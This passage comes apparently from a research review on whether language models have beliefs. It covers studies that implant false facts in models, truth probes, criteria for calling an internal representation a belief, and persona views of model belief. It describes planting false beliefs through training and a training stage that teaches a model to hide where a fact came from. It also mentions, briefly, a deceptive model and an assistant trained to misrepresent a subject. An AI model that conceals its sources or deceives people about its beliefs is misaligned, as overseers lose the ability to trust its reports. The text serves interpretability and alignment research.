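Slocum and colleagues next looked for a direction that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They included the true implanted facts so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting invented documents. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five conceivable events dated before then.

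Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model secretly disbelieved most of what it had learned. They found that one of these probes was partly responding to how normal a statement was, and the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. So the probe may have detected the tone in which the model learned a fact. It also responded to hypothetical scenarios, but treating a scenario as hypothetical, though closer to disbelieving it, is not the same.

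One truth probe can classify a claim as true while another classifies it as false, even when both are accurate on ordinary statements. Models can also behave inconsistently. The model trained on false physics used the inverse cube law to solve problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the lasting effect of training from a prompt alone. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a special field of the prompt before each document. After training, they could put a new false fact in that field. They use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes, and they counted a response as showing belief if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions,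 the share of such responses rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it makes more likely in the output. They counted how often words like "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the translation. These words appeared often when the original model's prompt contained a false fact, but with the trained model they appeared about as rarely for a false fact as for a true one.

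The trained model may really take the false fact to be true. But it seems to have learned a rule that whatever is in the special field counts as true, which looks more like accepting a premise than changing its mind. Words for falsity appeared more often when false statements were elsewhere in the system prompt than when the same statements were in that field. The model also abandoned its beliefs under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

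A further stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the field. This raised the rate of apparent belief, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also made their measure harder to trust, since a model can learn to stop mentioning the source of a fact without believing the fact any more than before.

### What would make a direction a belief?

The lack of an agreed definition of belief is a recurring problem for these experiments. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The standards have both a theoretical and a practical purpose, since a representation should function as a belief in the model and people should be able to find and interpret it.

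The representation should be accurate, meaning mostly right about things the model ought to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong couldn't do that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple things, such as whether it's raining, and leaves harder subjects, such as monetary policy, for later. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe meets this standard, because it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's datasets. But when it classifies an implanted falsehood as true, it is wrong about the world and possibly right about what the model believes, and accuracy can't show which matters. Herrmann and Levinstein begin with true beliefs because they are easier to check, and hope to extend the method to false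 ones once it is reliable.

**Coherence.** The representation should be roughly consistent with logic and probability, work on compound sentences, and stay the same when a statement is reworded. Passing this test isn't enough, because too many other features are also coherent, but a probe can fail it. Mallen and colleagues repeated their experiment on one model, Mistral 7B, using at least ten differently worded prompts for each task instead of one. The share of the gap recovered by CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while the share recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. The rewording affected the model's training as well as the probe's, so some of the fall may be due to what the model learned.

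**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the representation work on every subject. If a direction pointed to truth for cities and to falsehood for numbers, nobody could use it on a new subject. Poulis and colleagues found that arithmetic needs a later layer than simple facts, which looks like a failure of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept different layers, however, if a theory predicted which one to read for a given sentence. Finding the best layer by testing labelled examples of each task doesn't meet that condition. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity mostly for people's convenience. A model could track truth piecemeal, and it would then have beliefs in a sense, but no single representation of them.

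**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to keep dry in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Implanted beliefs don't always meet this standard. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) implanted beliefs about which behaviours earn rewards. It reports that in early experiments the beliefs reliably showed up when researchers asked about them but often had no visible effect on other tasks. Use is the hardest standard to check, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A model trying to deceive someone benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest model does, but will write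 something quite different.

None of the four tests can distinguish a model's own belief from that of a character it is playing. Suppose a model plays a careful, well-informed doctor throughout a conversation. A direction for what the doctor thinks would pass all four tests, because it would be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it to write the doctor's lines. But the model might stop using it as soon as the conversation ended.

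Requiring beliefs to be stable would help distinguish a model's own beliefs from what a person or character would say. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should persist over time, partly because a model can reasonably change its beliefs when a prompt gives it new information. Slocum and colleagues' robustness tests come close to a stability requirement, since they check whether a belief survives criticism and argument. These tests exclude the prompted beliefs that an ordinary truth probe accepts, but a very stubborn character would still pass them.

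### One believer or many?

Some researchers doubt that a language model has beliefs of its own. They think it produces characters, and that any beliefs belong to those characters. Sturgeon and colleagues trace this view to a 2023 paper by Shanahan and others, which treats a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. One commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' work applied this view to models that have only learned to predict human text. The commenter argued that such a model only simulates people, so it can have no secret knowledge of its own. The nearest thing would be a kind of average human opinion, which the model adjusts to suit whoever is supposed to be writing.

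Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a closely related objection, that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses what a system was trained for with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and people track the truth, at least about some things, because it helps them do that. Predicting text could likewise lead a model to track the truth.

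This is a good answer to the claim that prediction and belief are incompatible, but it doesn't show that the model has one set of beliefs. A model could represent both what is true about the world and what each of its characters thinks, without treating any of these as its own. Mallen and colleagues' results fit this possibility well. Their models represented the right answer and Bob's answer at the same time, and the name in the prompt determined which one they gave.

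"The model's own belief" could still mean at least two things. It could be the information that all the model's characters draw on, or what its usual character, the assistant, believes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* describes a recent account, the Persona Selection Model, which explains a chatbot's behaviour as that of an assistant persona that training selected and refined from the many the model learned from text. Related work has found a dominant direction in activations that reflects how strongly a model is operating as this assistant. If that is right, the assistant's beliefs may be stable enough to study, even if the underlying model has no beliefs.

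An assistant's beliefs can differ from the information shared across all the characters a model can play. For example, an assistant trained to avoid a subject might hold a false belief about it while the right answer remained available to other characters. Someone checking whether the model has dangerous knowledge would care about the shared information, but the assistant's own beliefs would be a better guide to how it will behave. Sturgeon and colleagues borrow a further distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers, between a model that only plays a role and one that has realized it, meaning that the character's beliefs have become the ones the model works with.

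One way to investigate this is to change the persona while keeping the statements fixed. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) applied probes for truth and morality to eight models playing liberal and conservative characters. On controversial statements, the persona sometimes shifted the probability a probe assigned, and all but one of the statistically significant shifts went in the expected direction. So even a probe that does well on ordinary facts can partly reflect what the character would say when the statement is controversial.

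Controversial statements make this hard to test, because many have no agreed answer for the characters to share. A more informative test would use plain facts that one character gets wrong, as Bob does. If a direction classified these statements the same way for every character, it would be tracking what the characters have in common, whereas if its classifications changed with the character, it would be tracking that character's view. A model could easily contain both kinds of direction, in which case "what does the model believe?" would have two correct answers unless the question specified which kind it meant.
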